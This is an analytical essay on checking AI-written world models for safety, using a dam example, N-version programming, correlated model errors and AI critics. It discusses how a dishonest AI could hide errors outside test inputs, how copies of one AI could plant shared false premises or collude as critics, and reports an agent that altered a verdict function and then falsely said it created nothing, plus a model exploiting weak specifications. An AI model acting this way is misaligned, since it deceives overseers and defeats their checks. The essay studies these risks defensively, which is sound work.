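In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that no limited testing scheme can be trusted with a general AI that keeps changing. His theorem concerns verifiers that judge the system at each stage only by its behaviour on a finite list of inputs. He calls such a verifier faithful if it approves every system that behaves correctly on the whole list. He proves that for any faithful verifier, there is a sequence of systems that it approves at every stage although each violates the safety property.

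The proof constructs a system that behaves correctly on the listed inputs and wrongly on all the others. Because the list is finite and the possible inputs are infinite, the system always violates the property on some input, but the verifier never detects the violation. The argument is valid and also applies to world models. A program that reproduces every day in the test records but is wrong about every other day will pass a test on those records.

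A builder can make a system that is right only on the test inputs if the list is fixed in advance, so that the builder can know it. If the tester draws fresh inputs at random after the builder has finished, a system that is wrong everywhere off the list will almost certainly fail. A system that is wrong on a fraction r of inputs passes n fresh tests with probability (1 − r)^n, so passing all n shows with 95% confidence only that r is below about 3/n.

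The theorem also assumes that the verifier sees only the program's behaviour. Someone who read the program would find a table of correct answers followed by an instruction to do something else. The theorem does not apply to proofs that cover infinitely many inputs without trying any of them, such as the proof about the dam, which covers every pattern of inflow up to 5 units a day.

Rejecting some safe plans makes a gatekeeper that demands proof less useful, but not less safe. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses verifiers that are not faithful because they either approve nothing or reject a system that is "genuinely safe". But the system in his argument has only behaved correctly on the listed inputs, so it may not be safe. He does accept that one fixed system can be verified, and that a system can stop after each change until the verifier has finished. If it keeps running, it has no certificate until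 then. A controller that updates itself every night and needs six hours of checking would run uncertified a quarter of the time.

He also concedes that the theorem doesn't show how often such systems arise. An ordinary error is unlikely to affect only cases outside the test set, but an AI trying to get its model approved has a reason to put errors there. Li and colleagues guard against this by generating new weather for each test and hiding the tolerances from the model. A river has only one historical record, and a language model may have seen the published parts during training. The dam's operators could use gauges whose readings nobody has published, or freeze the model and wait for new data. Waiting is slow, since a full year without an excess would only support a limit of about 0.8% on the daily chance of one.

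## Having several parties build the model independently

While they wait for new data, the dam's operators can ask a second team to model the river without seeing the AI's model. If the team's model allows inflows of up to 7 units a day and the AI's allows up to 5, at least one of them is wrong, and the operators know which number to investigate. They can find such errors without having a correct model to compare against, which nobody has for a river.

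Programmers have used this idea since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter picks the output that most of them give. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) lists several Airbus airliners and railway signalling systems among the users of software diversity. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, so the system has to do something safe. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

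Engineers have also tried this with formal specifications. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues produced two independent specifications in a formal language. They checked mathematically that the two were consistent and repaired the faults this revealed before anyone wrote the programs. In another experiment, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so Knight and Leveson note that they were independent only in syntax. Asking one AI for the same world model in three formats would have the same weakness.

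### Comparing models with different variables

Two programs written from one specification give answers in the same form, so a computer can compare them directly, but two world models may not have the same variables. The AI's model tracks only the water level. A team of hydrologists might also track the snow on the hills and the water in the soil, and calculate the inflow from rain and temperature.

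The operators can start by comparing the two models on the quantities in the safety specification. Both models have to predict the water level, because a proof about the level depends on it. The operators can choose a release plan and a weather record, run the hydrologists' model on them, and check whether the level stays inside the range that the AI's model allows. For example, if the hydrologists' model gives a level of 83 after one warm, wet day and the AI's model allows at most 81, the two models disagree.

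To cover every case, someone writes a translation from the hydrologists' detailed model to the AI's simple one. Here the translation just drops the snow and the soil. A prover can then test whether the AI's model is a sound abstraction of the detailed one. If the proof fails, the prover may report a counterexample, such as a day when warm rain falls on deep snow and 7 units arrive, and a hydrologist can judge whether that happens on this river.

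The reverse check will usually fail too, because the AI's model allows 5 units a day even in a drought, but that only makes the model cautious. If each model allows something the other rules out, a solver can search for a plan that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. People then look only at the disagreements that could change a decision.

The translation can also be wrong, so it becomes part of the trusted base. If one team measures the level in metres and the other in units of water, a wrong conversion factor can hide a real disagreement or create a false one. The operators should therefore not let the AI write the translation alone. Before any proof, they should also read the list of variables that only one team included. If the hydrologists modelled the river below the dam and the AI did not, the operators should ask why, and they don't need a proof to do so.

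### Acting on a disagreement

Investigating a disagreement is the best response, but it takes time, and the AI may need an answer today. A vote is quicker, but if two teams forgot about the snow and one remembered it, the vote would reject the only correct model.

A safer rule is to approve a plan only if the proof succeeds in every model. This rule works well when an author is untrusted. An AI that writes one of the models can block good plans by making its model too strict, but it cannot get a bad plan approved unless the proof also succeeds in all the other models.

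The rule rejects more good plans as the number of models grows. If each model wrongly rejects 10% of the good plans, independently of the others, five models together reject 41%. One careless team whose model allows an inflow of 20 a day would block every plan, and the operators would then have to investigate after all to decide whether to drop that model.

Even the most pessimistic model can be too optimistic, because causes that appear in separate models can occur together. Suppose one team's model includes melting snow and another's includes a storm, each of which can raise the reservoir by 12 units, but neither team thought of the other's cause. Starting from 80, the water reaches at most 92 in either model, so the plan passes both. If the storm arrives while the snow is melting, the water reaches 104. To find this failure, somebody has to merge the two models, which is new modelling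 work that can introduce its own errors.

### Why separate teams fail together

In N-version programming, two versions that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why this estimate is usually too optimistic, even when the teams never communicate.

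Let t(x) be the chance that a version picked at random, from all the versions that teams might have written, fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so t(x) varies. Let E stand for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one comes up. One version fails with probability E[t]. On a given input x, two separately written versions both fail with probability t(x) × t(x), so over all inputs

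P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

If two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability (E[t])². The actual probability is, on average, this plus the variance of t. Because the variance is never negative, two versions fail together on average at least as often as independence predicts. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard.

For example, let t be 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version fails 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.02). Both fail together 0.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.02), which is fifty times the 0.01% rate if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the input must be in the 2%, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too.

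For world models, an input might be a release plan together with a season, and a failure might be approving an unsafe plan. The table compares two rules for three models, again assuming that 2% of inputs are hard and the rest are easy.

| Chance that a model fails on a hard input | One model fails | At least two of three fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.056% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |
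| 60% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.43% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Majority voting doesn't help if each model has a 50% chance of being wrong on the hard inputs, and it increases the failure rate if the chance is higher. Eckhardt and Lee point out that adding more versions can then make the failure rate even higher. Requiring all three models to approve still helps at 50% and 60%, because a single correct model is enough to stop an unsafe plan. In the last row, every team makes the same mistake, so no rule for combining the models helps.

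Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a milder case, using assumed values because nobody had measured any. About 99% of inputs caused no version to fail, and each of the others caused at most one version in ten to fail. A vote among five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have reduced it more than 100,000-fold. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 versions instead of five.

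Shared errors are more dangerous when an AI searches for plans that pass. Suppose an AI submits 100 unsafe plans, each equally likely to be wrongly approved. With one model that wrongly approves 1% of unsafe plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. With two models that share errors as in the example, it is 39%. If the two models' errors were independent, it would be about 1%.

### Experiments with students and coding agents

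Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a reference program.

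Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, judging by the statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine 936 times. By chance they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

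About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of the points. They handled an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame this on a poor grasp of geometry, not on the specification, which an earlier project had already tested. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes.

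Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of them had described it inaccurately (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and concluded only that the method may improve reliability less than it would if versions failed independently, not that it doesn't work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 69 combinations drawn from five harnesses (the software that lets a model act as a coding agent), 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests, and most of the other 21 combinations produced no working program.

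On the million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the harness did not remove the overlap. Of the 158 pairs from different harnesses in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form an obtuse triangle.

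Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

However, a large part of this gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. Judging by the figures, about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. On those tests, a single program picked at random fails about 157 times and a vote among three fails about 131 times, so voting removed only a sixth of the shared failures. Comparing the three programs and refusing to act whenever they disagreed would have been much more effective, leaving about 20 failures.

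### Errors that language models share

A second 2026 study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues), covers many more tasks. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts each. They discarded the solutions that failed three basic tests, as someone choosing versions for a real system would. They also left out problems that nearly all solutions passed or nearly all failed, so the figures describe problems of middling difficulty.

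In 66% of pairs, the two solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% of pairs did. A single solution was fully correct 88% of the time. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues found that three solutions gave 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent and five gave 44%, so adding solutions brought the result little closer to independence.

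They also read about 650 faulty solutions. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. This is a problem for voting, because the solutions are less diverse than they look. It partly helps when comparing world models, because models that share a misunderstanding can still produce different numbers. Two models may both call a plan safe while one predicts a level of 90 and the other 97. The operators should therefore compare the predicted levels as well as the verdicts, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

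Language models also make the same mistakes outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

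Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, even when their companies and architectures differ. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues measured whether models choose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether they fail on the same tests. Kim and colleagues' result may overstate the problem, because mistakes in the answer key would also make the best models look wrong together. But neither study gives much support to a safety plan that expects better models to make more independent mistakes, because Nogueira and colleagues still found a strong overlap between solutions from the same strong model.

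Kim and colleagues report a related problem with AI judges. A judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. If the dam's operators ask another AI to settle a disagreement between two models, that AI may make the same errors as one of the parties.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much information a vote can discard. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone who looked into every disagreement and could recognise the right answer would have done far better than the vote. But 15 models would have produced a great many disagreements to look into, and recognising the right answer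 may be much harder for a question about a river than for a point of law.

### Counting models that share parts

Climate scientists have long faced this problem. Research centres in many countries run their own climate models, and scientists often average the results or treat the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty. But the centres borrow code from one another, such as the part that simulates the ocean, and some run several versions of one model. Twenty models therefore provide fewer than twenty independent estimates.

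A simple formula shows how many fewer. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The average of the n models is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.2 independent ones. However many models the scientists add, the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. The spread between the models is misleading for the same reason, because an error in a shared ocean component moves all the results in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged.

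Climate scientists can trace which models share code and give less weight to near-duplicates. For language models, the shared part is mostly the training data, which companies seldom publish. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

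### Which differences help

Some ways of producing variety work much better than others. The table below, from the study by Nogueira and colleagues, gives the share of the independent gain that a vote among three solutions achieved, depending on whether the three shared a given feature.

| Feature | The same in all three | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
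| Model | 27% | 44% |

Asking one AI the same question in several ways is therefore close to useless, and changing the model helps most. The choice of models also matters. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% with three versions and 69% with five. But no combination beat the strongest single model, so a group that decides by vote and includes weak models for variety can do worse than one good model.

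Different methods should help more than different authors who use the same method. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory of Eckhardt and Lee to versions developed by diverse methodologies, and finds that these lower the chance of simultaneous failure. If method A fails on input x with probability a(x) and method B with probability b(x), then

P(both fail) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

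Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For the dam, one team could estimate the largest inflow from rainfall and the shape of the land, and another from marks that old floods left on the river banks. A broken rain gauge would mislead only the first team. Aircraft designers similarly fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Changing only the formal language is a weaker check, since it mostly catches slips in the writing and doesn't correct the author's mistaken beliefs about the river.

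A model written by people is probably the most useful one in the group if the AI may be dishonest. The experiments above all concern honest mistakes. Copies of one AI with the same hidden aim could put the same false premise into each of their models without communicating, because each copy would work out which premise is least likely to attract attention. In the formula, t would then be 1 at the points that matter. The AI cannot put a false premise into a model that hydrologists wrote without its help, which is also a reason for a regulator to keep its own models.

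The hydrologists' model can be much shorter than the AI's. They might write only that the inflow never exceeds 7 a day, with a page of reasons. Confidence in a plan that passes in both models then does not depend on the AI alone. The short model will sometimes reject a plan that the AI's detailed model would allow, and the operators can examine each of those cases.

None of these experiments tested human-written and AI-written programs together, so they don't show how much the errors of the two overlap. The mistakes that Knight and Leveson describe concern angles, while the agents' most frequent mistake concerned circles, which suggests some difference. But language models learn from what people write, so a misconception common among hydrologists is probably common in the models' training text too.

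Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately built versions fail independently. By the 3/n rule, it takes as many test cases to show that two models fail together less often than a given limit as to show that one model fails less often than that limit, so adding a second model does not shorten the test.

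### A mistake in the common brief

All the teams start from the same brief. If it puts the limit at 100 when the dam's wall is safe only up to 95, every team will write 100 and the models will agree. They will also share an error if the brief includes a flow record from a gauge that reads 20% too low, or if it omits the town downstream and no team thinks of it. This is the case in the last row of the earlier table, where every version fails on the hard inputs. Seeing more models agree will make people more confident in the wrong number.

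Independent teams are quite good at finding places where a brief is unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage in the specification that allows two ways of measuring an angle, which give different answers in borderline cases. If one team reads "inflow" as the daily average and another reads it as the daily peak, their models will give different results, and the operators can then correct the wording. Comparing models won't reveal a sentence that is clear but mistaken, because the teams will all read it the same way.

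One remedy is to have the teams start working separately at an earlier stage. Littlewood and colleagues note that teams can begin from the broader engineering requirements and write their own formal specifications as well as their own programs. For the dam, the operators could give each team only the purpose, to produce electricity without endangering anyone, and let it decide what to measure and which limits to set. One team might then include the town. The teams will disagree more often, and their disagreements will be harder to resolve because they will have answered somewhat different questions. They will also still share any flaw in the purpose itself.

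Keeping the teams apart can also make mistakes in the brief harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Knight and Leveson compromised by letting their students email questions, and when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. The dam's operators could do the same. If a modeller asks why the limit is 100, the engineers may check the wall, but if they answer without checking, every team will get the same wrong number again.

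## Using competing AI systems to find faults in a model

One AI, the author, submits a model or a specification, and a rival AI, the critic, earns a reward if it shows a fault. A judge, which can be a person, a third AI or a program, decides whether the fault is real, and the author has to repair any fault the judge upholds. Comparing models from independent teams reveals a mistake only if the models disagree. A critic examines the finished model itself, so it can also object to a number that every team copied from the brief.

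The reward matters because language models tend to accept what they are given. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents in economic theory, cites a benchmark of false theorems on which the strongest AI tested wrote a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. If the dam's operators simply ask an AI whether the model is correct, the AI may approve a faulty one in the same way.

### Objections that a program can check

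If the dam's specification checks the water level only on day 10, the critic can submit a plan that lets the water reach 105 on day 6. A program can confirm that this plan meets the specification, and an engineer can see that it violates its intent, so nobody has to trust the critic or follow its reasoning.

A single case can also expose a fault that careful readers would miss. Bursuc and colleagues describe a specification for sorting a list and removing its duplicates. It required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An AI met this sensible-looking condition by returning the empty list, which makes both sides of the condition false for every number.

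If there is a correct program to compare with, a computer can do the engineer's part too. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a strong AI model write programs that satisfied AI-written specifications but did the wrong thing. It ran these programs on many inputs and kept every wrong output that a specification had accepted. These and other new tests raised the average number of wrong outputs used to test each task in a benchmark of Lean specifications from about 13 to 1,114. GPT-5.5's specifications passed on 68.8% of the tasks under the old tests and 44.4% under the new ones. The model calls for the whole expansion cost $58.89.

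*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a critic while the specification's author is still working on it. Once a Lean specification has passed all its tests, an AI writes new cases meant to break it. Lean's proof tools check whether the specification handles each case correctly, and if it doesn't, the author goes back to the requirement that the case came from. An AI judges only the cases that the proof tools can't settle, because the researchers consider AI judgments of a whole specification unreliable. With Claude Opus 4.5, the method scored 86.6% on the original version of the benchmark that Bai and colleagues made harder, so it would probably score lower on their version.

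Both methods need a reference program to supply the right answers, and nobody has one for a dam. An engineer has to check each case instead, so the critic should look for plans whose harm is obvious.

### Objections that need data

Suppose the critic objects that the model ignores melting snow. Calculations within the model can't settle this, because it doesn't include snow. The critic has to turn the objection into a prediction about the river, such as that the inflow on warm spring days is higher than the model allows. If the model limits the inflow to 5 units a day, one reliable reading of 6 shows that the model is wrong. If the model gives probabilities instead, a high reading might be due to chance, so the judge needs a statistical test.

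*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) automates this test. A language model reads a scientific model and a description of the data, then writes short programs that each compute one statistic on which the scientific model might be wrong. The system simulates many datasets from the scientific model, and the p-value is the share of them in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

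For the dam, the critic might propose the longest run of wet days. Say the longest run in the real record is nine days, and only one of 1,000 simulated records has a run that long. The p-value is then 0.001. If the critic proposed 24 statistics, the system multiplies the p-value by 24, because more attempts give more chances of a coincidence. The result, 0.024, is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

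To see whether this test stops a critic from inventing faults, the researchers simulated radon readings that depended on uranium and the floor of the house where someone took the reading. They gave the critics a model that left out the floor. The test kept five of 20 objections. Four were about the floor, and the fifth, also correct, was that the model got the range of readings wrong. A language model that criticised without a test recommended general extensions, and an AI that followed its advice often added every available variable, including two that had no effect. When the researchers simulated data from a correct model, the rate of false objections stayed close to the chosen threshold.

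CriticAL built on *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024), in which a language model's criticism in plain language guided the next round of models. *auto-psych* (2026), a later system that builds models of human thinking, requires the critic to commit to its statistics before running any of them. Otherwise the critic could try 100 statistics on a correct model and report only those that seemed to show a fault. At a threshold of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63% if the statistics were independent.

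A model can pass a test and still be faulty. If the dam's records come from years with little snow, the statistic will match, and a judge who relies on it will dismiss a true objection. Other objections cannot be tested against the records. If the critic says that the model leaves out the town downstream, a person has to decide whether the town matters. The judge should therefore be able to mark an objection as unresolved. *Theorist Toolbox* recommends keeping an explicit ledger of unproved claims, and a list of unresolved objections would serve the same purpose for the dam.

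### How many faults AI critics find

The best evidence on detection rates comes from code and mathematics, where researchers can find out which items are faulty. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra review Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The faulty functions had all passed the tests that came with the task but failed hidden ones, so their faults were harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of them in one reading and 30% in eight, with the eighth reading still adding about two percentage points.

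*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models each review 90 patches to the web framework Django at three levels of effort. Other AI agents had written the patches, 55 of which were wrong although they had passed the benchmark's tests. Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches, the lowest rate, and Haiku at low effort accepted 78%. Two of the three researchers work for a firm whose software relies on such reviews, so they had no obvious reason to make the reviewers look bad.

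*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposer and a validator to find errors in mathematical solutions. The proposer sees the whole solution, divides it into smaller and smaller pieces, and looks for errors in each. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The same AI model ranked a faulty solution below a sound one 68% of the time when judging whole solutions, and told serious errors from other proposed errors 90% of the time when judging single named errors. A critic should therefore have to say exactly where the fault is, which also helps a human judge.

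| Critic | What it read | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, one model, eight readings | Python functions | 30% | 16% |
| Dong, three model families, 20 readings | Python functions | 48% | 36% |
| Dong, one model, eight readings | Scientific code | 73% | 36% |
| Shen and colleagues, average of nine settings | Django patches | 41% | 9% |
| Nie and colleagues, proposer and validator | Research-level proofs | 58% | At most 5% |

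Nie and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% to save human reviewers work without losing rare correct proofs. But for the dam's operators, passing a bad model is worse than questioning a good one, so they should accept more false alarms to find more faults.

A reviewer's instructions can greatly affect how many faults it finds. Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to find what the visible tests don't cover, and the number of faulty functions flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25 of 56. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that would lead an AI model to the errors in 140 faulty proofs. The strictest set found 108 errors, and 12 sets together found 137. But they had tuned the instructions on those same proofs, and a different model using them found only 90. Some of the instructions also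 led the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

Some of the misses in these experiments come from unclear task requirements. Dong's reviewers from the first three model families never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty functions. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters agreed that the written requirement didn't settle the right answer. Shen and colleagues suspect that the requirements were also unclear for 32 of their 55 wrong patches. The reviewers are less to blame for these misses, but the dam's operators should still worry, because a safety specification is likely to leave out the same kind of unwritten requirement.

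### Faults that no critic sees

Three critics that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, if their misses were independent. Now suppose that half of each critic's misses are faults that none of them can see. These make up 10% of all faults. Each critic misses another 10%, which is one in nine of the remaining 90%, so all three miss

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

| Number of critics | Missed if independent | Missed if half of each one's misses are invisible to all |
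|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

A second critic is worth having, but after that the operators should look for a different kind. The experiments with separately written programs found that language models' errors overlap a great deal, and Dong's results fit this pattern. After 40 readings by models from six families, 32 of the 110 faulty functions (29%) were still unflagged.

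A critic that reads the author's work can also adopt the author's mistake. Naik and colleagues describe a model that repeated a proof's invalid step and then approved it. In another case the model filled in a missing argument and never reported the gap. One of their remedies was to tell the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

Another remedy is to have the critic work out what a model should include before reading it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a tool that checks code against a requirement. The AI first works out what should hold from the requirement alone, and only then sees the code. The dam's critic could likewise list everything that might raise the river before it opens the author's model. If the list includes snow and the model doesn't, the critic can object to the omission.

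A model looks like a poor critic of its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 47 percentage points fewer of the faulty scientific programs it had written than GPT-5.6 Terra did when reviewing the same programs. But Haiku also flagged fewer correct programs and may be a weaker or more lenient reviewer in general, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a critic sharing the author's blind spots.

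Critics that work in different ways are much less likely to miss the same faults. Dong planted faults in 140 datasets. A program that checked the data against their documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI reviewer flagged 65. Both missed the same 28, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent. In another test, a program that traced each number in a report back to its source flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their sources. It flagged none of the 25 reports whose sources contained the same false result, but the AI reviewer flagged 23 of them.

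### Invented faults and the judge's time

A critic that earns a reward for each fault it reports has a reason to report doubtful ones. Suppose a world model has 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong, and a critic flags 30% of the wrong statements and 16% of the right ones, the same rates at which Dong's reviewer flagged wrong and right functions. The judge, a hydrologist, would receive 15 real faults and 152 false ones. Checking them at an hour each would take her about four working weeks, and 35 faults would remain in the model. By the end, she might also be dismissing objections without reading them properly.

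This problem hardly arises with objections that a program can check, since a false one costs only computing time. For the rest, the operators can charge the critic for objections that fail. If the critic gains 1 when the judge upholds an objection and loses c when the judge rejects it, an objection with probability p of success is worth

p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive if p is greater than c / (1 + c). Without a penalty the critic should report everything. With c = 1 it reports only what it thinks is more likely right than wrong, which is too strict for a dam. A 20% chance that the model omits a cause of floods is worth an hour of a hydrologist's time, and c = 1/4 sets the bar at 20%. The judge should charge nothing for unresolved objections, or the critic will learn to avoid the hardest questions.

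Some flags scored as false alarms are probably worth reading. Dong checked every flag on supposedly clean reports and datasets and found that some pointed to real defects in his own test material. Shen and colleagues found that most of their reviewers' false alarms concerned behaviour that is also present in the official fix.

### Collusion and weak critics

A critic that is a copy of the author could work out which number the author has set too low and not report it, just as copies of one AI could plant the same false premise without communicating. The critic might report a few harmless faults to look diligent. A reward for finding faults won't change its behaviour if it cares more about the aim it shares with the author.

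If one counterexample is enough to settle a question, critics can hide a fault only if every critic that could find the counterexample colludes. A single honest critic, or a solver that searches for plans that break the engineers' rules, can expose the fault. If a judge has to weigh arguments instead, the colluding critics can argue against the honest one, and a judge who counts opinions will side with them. This is another reason to ask for objections that a program can check, and to have at least one person among the critics of a world model.

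None of the experiments described so far tested critics that were trying to protect an author. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a related problem. In this project, AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, and other agents search the specifications for counterexamples. Each counterexample becomes a test that the checking program must reject. Philipp also set AI attackers against the project's own safeguards, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before that, one attacker had altered the function that prints the verdict, but stated in its final report that it had created nothing. A critic that finds nothing may therefore have refused to look or written a false report, so the operators need a record of what it did.

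An honest critic may also be less capable than the author. Naik and colleagues found that smaller models missed errors in proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models did, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their attacks is limited by the model that writes them.

Weak critics do best where they can find faults by trial and error. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a small model learned to exploit weak Dafny specifications without being told to look for them. It also found specifications with a helper function that already contained the solution, and called that function. But a weak critic won't discover by trial and error that a river model has left out snow.

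### What silence from the critics is worth

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that serious failures may remain even when testers find none. It gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safety measures users got around within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months beforehand.

Some arithmetic shows how much silence should reassure the dam's operators. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model has a serious fault and that it has none. If the critics miss a share m of faulty models and raise an alarm on a share f of sound ones, the probability of a fault after the critics have found nothing is

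m / (m + 1 − f).

| Critics | m | f | Probability of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's reviewer, eight readings of a function | 70% | 16% | 45% |
| Shen and colleagues' reviewers, average | 59% | 9% | 39% |
| Three critics with shared blind spots | 10.1% | 0% | 9% |
| Three independent critics | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

If critics like Dong's report no fault, the probability that the model has one falls only from 50% to 45%. The figures for functions and patches may not apply to a river model, which is longer and which the critics can't run against hidden tests.

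The operators can estimate m for their critics by planting known faults in copies of the model. If the critics find 16 of 20, they miss about 20%, although with so few faults the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Philipp, who tested his safeguards with planted defects, points out that this method covers only attacks that somebody can name. A critic that colludes with the model's author might also recognise the planted faults and report only those.

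As with repeated attempts at a proof, the critics' silence is weaker evidence after many rounds of revision, because each round removes faults they can see and leaves the ones they can't. An AI that knows the critics well can also choose a fault they consistently miss. For that fault, m is close to 1, so if the critics raise no false alarms, their silence leaves the probability at about 50%.

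## Reducing how much has to be trusted

Tests, rival models and critics are all ways to find faults in the documents a proof relies on. The dam's operators can also rewrite those documents to contain fewer claims that could do harm if false. People can then give more attention to each remaining claim.

### Models that leave a question open

A world model can often avoid a doubtful claim by allowing every possibility. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the world model should cover all effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. Nobody is likely to write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, so the paper suggests that the model allow everything a person might do. The proof then has to hold in every case, so nobody has to judge which cases are likely.

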